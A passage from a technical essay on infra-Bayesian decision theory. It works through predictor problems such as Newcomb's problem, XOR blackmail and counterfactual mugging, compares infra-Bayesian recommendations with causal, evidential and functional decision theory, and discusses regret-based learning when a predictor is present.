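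The number of rounds needed grows as e shrinks, because the approximate formula depends only on the product of e and n. If Omega errs once in a million times, reducing the worst-case loss to 0.037 takes about ten million rounds instead of a thousand. An agent that expects to play only a few thousand rounds would therefore hardly notice the difference between a nearly perfect predictor and a perfect one, though the difference matters in theory. With a perfect predictor, no number of rounds helps, because Murphy can have Omega foresee "always two-box" every time without losing any mass, and the two policies stay tied at 0.999.

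The results change somewhat if Nirvana gives the maximum reward only from the contradiction onwards, as in the finite version that Diffractor and Vanessa describe, because earlier losses then still count. Over 1,000 rounds with e = 0.01, Murphy would have Omega predict correctly for the first 313 rounds and mispredict from then on, which gives a worst-case mean loss of about 0.099. This is more than twice the 0.037 above, but it also falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Appel listed a proper treatment of this version as future work, and expected difficulties with mispredictions that the agent can expose only far in the future.

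### The 2025 convergence theorem

Gelb proves that repetition works for every problem that is pseudocausal in her sense. The agent plays an endless series of episodes, each with the same finite number of steps. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the loss in episode k (counting from 0) has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, so the weights sum to one. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives the distant future more weight and each individual episode less.

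The theorem has two parts:

- As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve in the supra-POMDP converges to the lowest true loss in the Newcombian problem.
- If a family of policies, one for each γ, comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the supra-POMDP as γ approaches 1, then it also comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the Newcombian problem.

The second part matters more for behaviour, because an accurate estimate of its loss doesn't benefit an agent unless it also chooses a good policy.

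Let L* denote the lowest true loss in one episode. The proof first shows that the optimal loss in the supra-POMDP cannot be below L*, then that it cannot stay above L* by any fixed amount.

1. Murphy can always have Omega foresee the agent's actual policy. The worst-case loss of any policy is therefore at least its true loss, and no policy can do better than L*.
2. Let the agent play π*, the optimal policy from the definition of pseudocausality, in every episode. Suppose Murphy runs an episode in which no mass goes missing. Then π* could produce every history that follows from the policy Omega foresaw. By pseudocausality, the foreseen policy is also optimal, so the loss is L*. To push the loss in an episode above L*, Murphy must give up some mass.
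3. Observations and actions are finite in number, so Murphy has only finitely many choices per episode that matter. There is therefore a largest share of mass, s, that can remain after a harmful episode, and s is less than 1. In the noisy transparent problem, s is 1 − e.
4. Suppose Murphy makes m episodes harmful. The remaining mass is at most sᵐ, and no episode has a loss above 1, so the total loss is at most sᵐ.
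5. The harmful episodes also have limited weight. Even if they all come first, when they count most, the total loss is at most (1 − γᵐ) + γᵐL*.

If m is large, the bound in step 4 is close to zero. If m is small, the bound in step 5 is close to L* once γ is close enough to 1. Murphy's best choice of m is in between, as it was in the table. But even that choice cannot keep the loss above L* by a fixed amount as γ approaches 1.

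The second part of the theorem follows from the same inequalities. A policy's true loss is at least L* and at most its worst-case loss, so if the worst-case loss approaches L*, the true loss does too.

If prediction is perfect in the transparent problem, the proof fails at step 2 because Murphy can impose an empty box in every episode without losing any mass, which makes s effectively 1.

The theorem requires only that s be less than 1, so it gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes. An Omega that errs once in a hundred times and one that errs once in a trillion both meet this requirement, although the second would need ten billion times as many episodes. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right supra-POMDP as its hypothesis. Under that assumption, it shows that the possibility of mispredictions does no lasting harm if the problem is pseudocausal.

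### Repairs for a perfect predictor

Three methods from Appel's 2020 work apply even if Omega never makes a mistake.

With **deliberate exploration**, the agent has an intended policy, but on each round it flips a coin that has a small chance of making it do the opposite. Omega foresees both the intention and the result of the flip. If the agent is going to explore, Omega does the opposite of what it would normally do with the box. The agent reaches Nirvana if the action it intends on seeing the box differs from the intention Omega foresaw.

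Suppose Omega predicts that the agent intends to always two-box, but the agent intends to one-box when it sees a full box. Without exploration, Omega leaves the box empty and nothing exposes the error. When the coin lands on "explore", Omega expects the agent to do the opposite of two-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, but the coin makes it take both. Its intention does not match Omega's prediction, so it reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, Murphy therefore avoids the misprediction.

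Omega must foresee the coin flip. If it predicted only the agent's intention, it would leave the box empty every round, and the agent would never see the full box that would expose the error.

Exploration gives the agent occasional bad rounds. If it explores 1% of the time and intends to always one-box, it gets $1,000,000 on ordinary rounds. On exploration rounds, Omega knows that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The average is $990,010 (arithmetic from Appel's rules and the usual payoffs). If Nirvana is infinite, the exploration rate can be arbitrarily small, and so can the average loss. More importantly, this version is a different problem from the original, because the agent must have an intention separate from its action, and Nirvana must depend on the intention.

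**Infinitesimal chances of Nirvana.** The second repair keeps the agent's behaviour as it is and changes what counts as a probability. Simply treating a perfect Omega as the limit of noisy ones fails, because belief sets are closed, meaning they include their limits. Suppose the agent knows only that e is above 0 and at most 0.01. For every such e, mispredicting a one-boxer gives it some chance of Nirvana, so the misprediction has infinite value. As e shrinks to zero, the mispredicted environments approach one in which the box is always empty and there is no chance of Nirvana. The agent's value at that limit is only $1,000, so Murphy picks it.

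Appel solves this by recording whether Nirvana is possible separately from how probable it is. A surmeasure consists of an ordinary measure and a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible", but one with probability zero may be too. In that case, Appel writes the probability as 0⁺ and treats it as infinitesimal. Because Nirvana's reward is infinite, Murphy avoids even an infinitesimal chance of it.

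The labels also affect which surmeasures are close together. If two surmeasures differ on whether some short history ending in Nirvana is possible, they are far apart, however similar their probabilities. As e shrinks, the environments with mispredictions therefore no longer approach one where Nirvana is impossible. In their limit, the box is still empty with probability one, but Nirvana remains labelled as possible. Appel proves that adding all the limits under this notion of distance to the ordinary measures gives exactly the surmeasures.

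This leads to a second translation theorem. The first showed that Nirvana can be added to a pseudocausal hypothesis and then removed to recover the original, and the second extends this to all acausal hypotheses. The method is similar, except that whenever a policy could depart from the foreseen one, even in a situation of probability zero, the resulting history ending in Nirvana counts as possible. Appel calls the result a surcausal hypothesis. It corresponds to a set of environments that can contain infinitesimal probabilities.

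In the transparent problem, an Omega that wrongly predicts "always two-box" still leaves the box empty with probability one. But the history "full box, takes one, Nirvana" is now possible for the agent, so Murphy doesn't choose the misprediction. The worst case for one-boxing on a full box is again $1,000,000.

This repair works only with infinite Nirvana, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing, so it keeps the mathematical complications of infinite reward. Repetition cannot replace the infinite reward, because an event of probability 0⁺ removes no mass from any round. Kosoy has mentioned versions of the theory that use noise or infinitesimals to weaken the pseudocausality condition, but grants that they might be contrived. That seems fair for the infinitesimals, because an agent could never learn from experience whether an event that never happens is impossible or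 has probability 0⁺, yet its whole policy depends on the difference.

**Acausal hypotheses without environments.** We can also leave Nirvana out and give the agent the belief function that lists the true outcome of each policy. The agent then picks one of the two policies that one-box on a full box. Misprediction is impossible under this belief function because it includes no outcome in which the predictor is wrong.

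This option keeps much of the theory. Appel's results on updating also cover acausal hypotheses, so the agent can update on what it sees and still follow its original plan, as long as the update is defined. The agent can also average several acausal hypotheses into a prior. Surmeasures are needed only to describe the hypothesis as a set of environments.

But the agent no longer has a description of a world that responds to one action at a time, so it must compare complete policies. This option is also the most open to the complaint that the modeller has put the answer in by hand, since the modeller explicitly writes into the list that one-boxers find the box full.

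Using the acausal hypothesis directly seems the most transparent of the three repairs if the aim is only to state the best policy. Exploration looks more promising for an agent that has to learn, because it exposes mispredictions with nonzero probability. The argument from repeated rounds should then also apply to finite Nirvana, with the exploration rate replacing e.

### Predictors that look infinitely far ahead

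Even the acausal class leaves out some predictors, because the 2020 theory imposes a continuity condition that limits how much distant parts of a policy can affect the present.

It uses two notions of distance. The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 and t is the first time at which they act differently. Two policies that agree for a million rounds are therefore very close. The distance between two sets of a-measures is the furthest one might have to travel from a point in either set to reach the other set. The condition requires that a small change in the policy produce only a small change in its set of Nirvana-free a-measures. (The theory first discards members with very large scales or constants, which never affect the worst case but would make the distances infinite.)

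An Omega that looks only a hundred rounds ahead satisfies the condition. If the agent changes its plans for round one million, Omega's behaviour changes only in the hundred or so rounds before that, which barely affects the distance. Omega may also examine the entire infinite policy if the influence of later rounds fades.

The Omega that demands one-boxing forever fails the condition. The policies "one-box forever" and "one-box until round one million, then two-box once" are almost the same by this measure, but the box in round one is full under the first policy and empty under the second. Moving the exception to round one billion brings the policies closer together but doesn't change what the box contains under either.

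Appel needs the condition to prove that a best policy exists. Without it, Omega could pay t/(t + 1) million dollars to an agent that will first two-box in round t, and nothing to an agent that never will. Two-boxing later is always better, but never two-boxing is worst of all, so there is no best policy. The condition rules out this kind of predictor, but it also rules out some for which a best policy exists. For example, the best policy against the Omega that demands one-boxing forever is to comply.

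The excluded case resembles the limit of ever smaller errors. Suppose the agent will one-box forever, and Murphy has Omega predict that it will first two-box in round t. The box stays empty until the agent proves Omega wrong by one-boxing in round t. Murphy can make t arbitrarily large, and in the limit the box is always empty and the agent never proves Omega wrong. If Nirvana gives the maximum reward only from round t onwards, and the agent discounts later rounds, then proving Omega wrong is worth almost nothing when t is large enough, even if t is finite.

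Gelb's setting avoids the difficulty because the predictor foresees only what the agent will do in the current episode, which has a fixed length. Appel calls the continuity condition fairly natural. In his view, it means that an agent should be able to learn how a policy-dependent environment works by committing itself for a limited time rather than forever.

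## Blackmail, counterfactual mugging and comparison with other decision theories

An evidential agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing is no evidence that infra-Bayesianism adds anything to evidential decision theory. XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are better tests because an evidential agent loses money in both. Gelb models both with the supra-POMDP construction, in which the agent minimises its worst-case loss and probability mass is removed whenever the forecast is contradicted.

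### XOR blackmail

An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The letter states that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends it if, and only if, that statement is true. ("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "one or the other but not both".)

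| Agent's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|--|--|--|
| Pay | Letter arrives, agent pays $1,000 | No letter, $1,000,000 of damage |
| Refuse | No letter, no cost | Letter arrives, $1,000,000 of damage |

An agent that pays loses $10,990 on average, and one that refuses loses $10,000.

An evidential agent with the letter in hand pays. If it pays, the letter can be true only if there are no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000. If it refuses, there must be termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000. These inferences are correct, but paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, which is the case 1% of the time under either policy. The only effect of a policy of paying is that the letter comes 99% of the time instead of 1%. A causal agent refuses, because the termites are either there or not, and paying costs another $1,000 in both cases.

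Gelb sets the loss at 0 for no cost, 0.001 for $1,000 and 1 for $1,000,000.

| Agent's policy | Blackmailer foresaw paying | Blackmailer foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 (no mass lost) | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (0.01 of the mass lost) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (0.99 of the mass lost) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (no mass lost) | 0.01 |

Mass disappears wherever a letter arrives and the agent does the opposite of what the blackmailer predicted. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts a refusal, the letter comes only when there are termites, so the agent's payment removes 0.01 of the mass. The remaining 0.99 is a house with no termites and no letter. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, so the agent's refusal removes 0.99 of the mass. The remaining 0.01 is a house with termites and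 no letter.

Neither misprediction raises the agent's loss above its true value, so the agent refuses. The two worst cases differ by 0.00099, which corresponds to the $990 that a payer hands over on average.

### Counterfactual mugging

Here a predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing gains nothing. (The version that Kosoy described on AXRP has a prize of $1,000,000, which raises the payer's average to $499,950.)

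Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, because paying costs $100 and neither paying nor refusing causes or indicates anything else of value.

On Gelb's scale, the loss is 1 for paying $100, about 0.990 for ending up with nothing, and 0 for receiving $10,000.

| Agent's policy | Predictor foresaw paying | Predictor foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
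| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 (heads contradictory) | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 (heads contradictory) | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

Murphy could deprive the payer of its prize by having the predictor foresee a refusal. But the payer would contradict that forecast on heads, so the branch in which the payer hands over $100 would no longer count toward the payer's loss. That branch contributes 0.5 to the loss, and the missing prize would contribute only 0.495.

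With a biased coin, the margin can be much smaller. If heads comes up 1% of the time, the payer's true loss is 0.01, but Murphy can raise it to 0.980 by having the predictor foresee a refusal, because the agent can rarely prove the forecast wrong. Refusing still has a loss of 0.990, so the agent pays, but its worst-case value greatly underestimates how well it will do. These figures are calculated using Gelb's scale. Repeated rounds would bring the estimate closer to the truth, as they do with a noisy Omega.

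### Paying after the coin has landed

Paying looks best before the flip, but the agent has to hand over the money after seeing heads. It still pays because its update keeps the reward from tails as a constant, which differs for each forecast.

The agent maximises worst-case reward, where reward is one minus loss. Paying $100 gives a reward of 0, ending up with nothing gives about 0.01, and both the prize and a contradiction give 1. Heads has probability 0.5. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would pay, tails would have brought the prize, so the constant is 0.5. If it foresaw that the agent would refuse, tails would have brought nothing, so the constant is 0.005.

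| After heads | Predictor foresaw paying | Predictor foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
| **Keeping the constant** | | | |
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Ignoring tails** | | | |
| Pay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An agent that ignored tails would refuse to pay, as causal and evidential agents do. With the constants included, the worst cases are 0.5 and 0.01, the same as before the flip, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

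Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that agents following the classical theories would commit before the flip to paying if they could, but they have no internal means of doing so and need what she called "an external crutch". A sceptic can accept that such a commitment would be worth making and still ask why an agent that never made one should pay. The update rule does not answer this, because Kosoy and Appel required it to agree with the best advance plan. That plan seems the right standard for an agent designer, who chooses a policy before any coin lands. The mathematics does not settle whether it is rational for someone who has already seen heads to follow it.

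### Recommendations compared

Bold in the next table marks recommendations that match the best policy. Gelb compares the theories on every problem in the table except the hitchhiker, whose row follows from the same rules.

| Problem | Best policy | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | **One-box** | **One-box** |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | **Refuse** | Pay | **Refuse** |
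| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | **Pay** |
| Transparent boxes, Omega's rule depends on the empty box | One-box on empty, two-box on full | Always two-box | Undefined on empty | **One-box on empty, two-box on full** |
| Transparent boxes, Omega's rule depends on the full box | One-box on full | Always two-box | Undefined on full | Tie between one-boxing and two-boxing on full |
| The same, but Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake | One-box on full | Always two-box | Two-box on full | **One-box on full, given enough rounds** |
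| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect driver | Pay on arrival | Refuse | Undefined on arrival | Tie between paying and refusing |

The evidential answer is undefined when one of the options has probability zero. A perfect Omega whose rule depends on the full box never shows a full box to an agent that would two-box on it. Seeing a full box and taking both is therefore impossible for that agent, so the expected reward conditional on doing so is undefined. Occasional mistakes by Omega make the event possible, but they do not help the evidential agent, because it already sees the million and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

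Infra-Bayesianism is the only one of the three decision theories that never recommends a strictly worse policy in these problems. It fails to single out the best policy in two of the problems, both of which violate the pseudocausality condition.

### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose the output with the best consequences, taking into account everywhere the function is computed, including inside a predictor. The theory is close to updateless decision theory, and on AXRP Kosoy used the two names for much the same idea. Functional decision theory recommends the best policy in every row of the table.

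Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that it can run as code in an agent that learns from its environment.

The approximation fails when a perfect Omega decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full. An agent using functional decision theory one-boxes in this case, while the infra-Bayesian agent remains indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. More time or computing power does not shrink this gap.

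Kosoy argues that the excluded problems are unnatural because no real agent is certain which decision problem it faces. An agent that saw something to which the problem gave probability zero should conclude that it was in a different problem. This is a reasonable defence of leaving such cases out of a theory of learning. But leaving them out means that the theory approximates functional decision theory only on problems where a harmful forecast has some chance of being exposed.

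Even on those problems, the two theories can disagree at first. In another of Kosoy's examples, Omega flips a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. A functional agent presses A on both results (or B on both) and gets $4. A causal or evidential agent that expects to press C will press C, since it believes A would not match its choice on the other result.

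Suppose the loss is 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing. Pressing C on both results has a worst-case loss of 0.25. If the agent presses A on both, Murphy makes Omega predict A on heads and C on tails. The agent then gets nothing on heads and contradicts the prediction on tails, for a loss of 0.5, so in a single round the infra-Bayesian agent presses C. Over n rounds, each misprediction removes half of the mass, and the worst-case mean loss of always pressing A falls to 0.5/n. This is better than always pressing C when n is at least 3.

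The button problem also shows that adding the same constant to every loss can change the agent's choice, a property Kosoy calls odd. Take losses of 0.3 for $4, 0.425 for $3 and 0.8 for nothing. These express the same preferences as before, since each is half the old loss plus 0.3. But always pressing A now has a worst case of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and always pressing C has one of 0.425, so the agent presses A even in a single round. A contradiction still has a loss of 0, so when all the other losses rise, Murphy gives up more loss by mispredicting. Adding a constant does not change the choices made by the other decision theories. Kosoy has studied what happens as the constant grows without limit. The agent then gets every problem that passes Gelb's test right in one round, but she doubts that it could learn, because tiny changes in probability can abruptly change its choices.

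Gelb's other claim, that the infra-Bayesian theory can run as code, holds up better, but the advantage is narrow. Functional decision theory requires knowing what would happen if a fixed function returned something other than its actual output. Nobody has a general account of such counterfactuals, and Kosoy regards functional decision theory as ill-defined for that reason. But Gelb's problems already include a map from each policy to its outcomes. Given that map, a functional agent is just as easy to program, because it computes each policy's expected loss and picks the lowest. The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only if it can work with less than the full map or learn what it needs from experience.

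Kosoy also sees a tension in judging her theory by its agreement with a theory she considers ill-defined, and suggests a different standard. A decision theory passes if an agent that follows it never needs to bind itself in advance. Causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem, where the agent would want to bind itself to one-boxing, and evidential decision theory fails in XOR blackmail, where the agent would want to bind itself to refusing. Kosoy states that the version of her theory with an unlimited constant passes in every pseudocausal problem of this type. Her standard seems fairer because it judges each theory by its own evaluation of the options.

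### Evidential or updateless reasoning in disguise

A reader of one introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that its agent looks just like an evidential agent that gives zero credence to worlds where Omega is wrong, and that Nirvana only obscures the similarity. The author agreed about Newcomb's problem but pointed to counterfactual mugging, where only the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

The answer is correct about evidential decision theory as usually stated, in which the agent updates on what it sees and then compares actions. But an evidential agent could instead compare whole policies before seeing anything. Conditional on a policy of paying the mugger, it would expect to gain $4,950, so it would choose that policy. It would also refuse the blackmailer, because refusing has an expected loss of $10,000 and paying has one of $10,990. With a perfect Omega, it would one-box on seeing a full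 box, whereas for the infra-Bayesian agent one-boxing only ties. So counterfactual mugging shows the value of choosing policies in advance, which does not require sets of measures or Nirvana.

Another reader asked why one should not simply combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory (UDT). The reply was that realizability is the main reason, though Diffractor and Vanessa also say that their theory "naturally leads to an implementation of UDT".

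One argument for this reply is that a complete model of the world would have to contain the agent and its model, which leads to a regress. A reader objected that this regress is not inevitable. Programs called quines print their own complete source code, and an agent could store a compressed description of a regular world with a gap where the description belongs. A counting argument shows that a small agent cannot encode every possible large world, but it may only need to encode the likely ones.

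The objection defeats the regress argument, but not the argument from limited computing power. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, a Bayesian agent that can use only hypotheses that are easy to compute is certain that the world itself is easy to compute, which is false. A compressed description does not help if the agent lacks the computing power to run it.

Realizability is therefore a good reason to prefer sets of distributions to a single one, but none of the problems in the table tests it. In each, a policy-choosing Bayesian needs only a short list of what follows from each policy, and it does at least as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Showing an advantage would require a problem in which something responds to the agent's policy and the agent also cannot assign probabilities to part of what happens.

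### The two-boxer's objection

Defenders of two-boxing object for a different reason. The dominance argument compares the options with the contents of the box held fixed. Gelb's construction never makes that comparison, because it treats two of the four cases as contradictions. Two-boxers say this assumes the dependence between choice and contents that is in dispute.

*Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell, 2023) opens with a case from James Joyce to illustrate the dispute. A man in a rough neighbourhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10, and people who refuse find their windshields smashed, at a cost of $400. Whether or not the windshield breaks, the driver is $10 better off by refusing. Yet refusing is a mistake, because it makes the damage more likely. If the chance of damage is 10% after paying and 90% after refusing, paying costs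 $50 on average and refusing costs $360.

Dominance arguments are therefore valid only when the states of the world are independent of the action. In evidential decision theory, this means that the action carries no information about the state, while in causal decision theory it means only that the action does not influence the state. The two theories agree on the windshield case but differ on Newcomb's problem, where the choice gives information about the box's contents but does not affect them.

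In the infra-Bayesian model, a policy's value is what an agent with that policy receives when the predictor foresees it correctly. Two-boxers deny that a rational agent should maximise this, so the model's one-boxing cannot persuade someone who accepts the causal standard. The model's standard is still explicit, and it matters in practice to anyone who builds agents, since one-boxers leave with more money. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that Omega has chosen to reward irrational agents.

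Blackwell aims to express evidential and causal decision theories using sets of desirable gambles, a framework for imprecise beliefs, without choosing between the theories. A gamble assigns a payoff to every outcome, and a set of desirable gambles contains those the agent strictly prefers to its current position. Researchers who use such sets normally assume that actions do not affect the states. Blackwell drops this assumption and considers theories in which the agent supposes it performs an action, revises its beliefs accordingly, and then calculates expected utility. In evidential decision theory, the agent revises its beliefs by conditioning on the action, and in causal decision theory, by imagining an intervention.

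One method keeps the agent's belief set and changes the gamble that represents each action. It works for the main versions of causal decision theory and probably for functional decision theory, but not for evidential decision theory in general. A second method keeps the usual gambles and builds a new set from the revised beliefs, giving each action an equal but artificial probability. This works for every theory of this type. The probabilities have to be artificial because what an agent expects to do cannot be inferred from its bets on its own actions, as it can perform whichever action wins the bet. Appel's requirement that a belief set leave the agent's own choice open rests on a similar idea.

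Blackwell's framework ranks one action above another only if every distribution in the set supports that ranking (apart from a few comparisons that follow from dominance over all outcomes), so it can leave two actions unranked. The infra-Bayesian rule instead compares the actions' worst cases, so it always ranks them, though they may tie. Blackwell leaves learning, updating and sequences of choices to future work, the areas where infra-Bayesianism is claimed to have its main advantage over the alternatives.

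## Learning that a predictor is present

An agent whose only hypothesis describes Omega correctly has nothing to learn, but a learning agent starts with a class of hypotheses and does not know which are true. Infra-Bayesianism's claimed advantage over other theories depends on how well such an agent does and whether it learns to take one box.

### Regret against every hypothesis

The regret of a policy against a hypothesis is its worst-case loss under that hypothesis minus the lowest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, has regret that tends to zero against every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. These policies cannot depend on which hypothesis is true. A higher γ gives the far future more weight, so the agent loses little by exploring for longer.

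Some classes of environments are not learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two environments in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to Heaven or to Hell, and the action that leads to Heaven in one leads to Hell in the other. Whatever the agent does first, it has high regret in one of them. An Omega that decided after round one whether to fill the box in all later rounds could create the same problem. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle such traps.

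An agent has better prospects of learning when there are no traps. In a bandit problem, each outcome depends only on the latest action, as with a row of slot machines. An infra-bandit assigns a credal set of outcomes to each action, and every class of infra-bandits is learnable. Every class of processes with finitely many hidden states and transitions given by credal sets is also learnable, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

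In the method for infra-bandits, the agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero. Suppose the best action has a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 under the true hypothesis. Murphy knows the agent's method and may make a bad action look good for a while. But the agent keeps playing the bad action only while that action's average loss is below the best action's, which in the long run is at most 0.3, so Murphy cannot keep the agent's average loss above 0.3 this way.

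An agent with a prior over a learnable, countable class of hypotheses also learns the class if the prior gives every hypothesis positive weight and the agent follows the policies with the best weighted value. This is because regret is never negative, so the regret against one hypothesis is at most the weighted average regret divided by that hypothesis's weight. For example, if a hypothesis has weight 0.01 and the average regret is 0.001, the regret against that hypothesis is at most 0.1.

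### A guarantee without a complete model

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain what low regret achieves, using rewards instead of losses. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, because each may describe only one of its properties. An agent with low regret against the whole class gets an average reward close to or above the highest worst-case value that any true hypothesis offers. So for every property in the class that the environment has, the agent does about as well as it could have ensured by knowing that property from the start.

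Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits. Before each bit, it can guess the value, for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass, for a reward of 0.5. One of its hypotheses is that every even-numbered bit is 0. If that is true, guessing 0 on even bits and passing on odd ones guarantees an average of 0.75, and an agent with low regret will average about that or better. The odd bits might come from the weather, or from a program too large for the agent to run. The agent does not need to model them, because a hypothesis can be true without describing every bit.

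The guarantee applies to each hypothesis separately. If it is also true that every odd-numbered bit is 1, an agent that knew both facts could get every bit right. But if the class contains the two facts only as separate hypotheses, the guarantee is still 0.75. It rises only if the class also contains a hypothesis that combines them.

An agent with low regret can also behave foolishly when things go well. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", and gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If the agent has had enough good luck unexplained by any of its hypotheses, it may touch the stove without adding much to its regret. Murphy would never have allowed that much luck just to burn the agent, so the mistake does not affect the worst case. Similarly, an agent could two-box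 after a run of unexplained good luck.

A hypothesis that is only roughly informative can rule out some of these mistakes. Suppose bad observations come at exactly the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. No process with finitely many states produces this sequence, but a simple hypothesis can require positions divisible by 4 or 9 to be good and leave the others unrestricted. Murphy could then make two-thirds of the positions bad, while the square-free sequence makes about 61% of them bad. If the agent made a serious mistake on every round whenever it saw the square-free sequence, Murphy would choose that sequence, giving up bad observations at about 6% of positions to cause the mistake. An agent with low regret against this hypothesis therefore cannot behave that way.

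### From low regret to one-boxing

In the supra-POMDP for Newcomb's problem, Murphy can always have Omega foresee the agent's actual policy, so two-boxing raises the agent's loss in each round by 0.998, from 0.001 to 0.999. If the agent's regret is r, the discount-weighted share of rounds in which it two-boxes is at most r/0.998. As γ approaches 1 and regret tends to zero, this share must also tend to zero. Gelb therefore concludes that an agent with this supra-POMDP among its hypotheses must learn to one-box to have low regret.

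The same reasoning applies to XOR blackmail, but the agent needs much lower regret before the guarantee affects its behaviour. A policy of always paying has a regret of only 0.00099, because the termites cause nearly all of the loss under either policy. An agent with a regret of 0.001 could therefore still pay every time.

Both conclusions require the predictor to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the only true hypothesis in the agent's class is that the opaque box may be full or empty, whatever the agent does. This hypothesis is true of Omega, but two-boxing has the better worst case under it, a guaranteed $1,000 a round. An agent that always two-boxes therefore has no regret relative to this hypothesis, even though it receives only the guaranteed $1,000 a round from Omega.

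The agent therefore still needs a weaker form of realizability. Its hypothesis class must contain a property that is both true and useful, but need not contain an exact description of the world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explicitly assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis, though each hypothesis specifies the environment only partially. This is a large improvement over full realizability for a regularity such as "even bits are 0", which the agent can state without describing anything else. With a predictor, the useful property is a link between what the agent would do and what it finds. A hypothesis that omits this link can be worthless even if it correctly describes Omega's appearance, boxes and voice.

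Kosoy expects a suitable class to contain some informative property of the real world, because one can replace each hypothesis that is too complex to use with a simpler set that contains it. This doesn't help with predictors if the simpler set drops the dependence on policy, because the result is then the useless hypothesis above.

### Predictors that match each act

In the repeated opaque-box problem, if Omega correctly predicts every act, including exploratory ones, the agent's observations are exactly the same as if a machine filled or emptied the box after the agent chose. The agent can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary bandit with two arms, one paying $1,000,000 and the other $1,000.

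An agent needs no special theory to learn how to act when a predictor is present. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that keeps an average reward for each action will one-box after trying both a few times.

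This learner has not discovered that a predictor is present, and it does not need to, because the best policy is the same against the machine as against a predictor. Successful one-boxing in this version is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can learn about predictors.

### Predictors that read probabilities

The problem becomes harder if Omega knows how likely the agent is to one-box but not what it will do on a particular round. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), where rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy, which may be random, as well as on its actions. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car. If other drivers know that the car nearly always gives way, they cut it off more often, so the results of driving carefully today depend on how carefully the car drives in general.

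In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 units of reward or nothing, and the clear box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, Omega fills the opaque box with probability p, whatever the agent goes on to do that round. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The average for the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average for the policy |
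|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

(The figures are arithmetic from these rules. For the policies that never take one of the actions, the table shows what that action would pay.)

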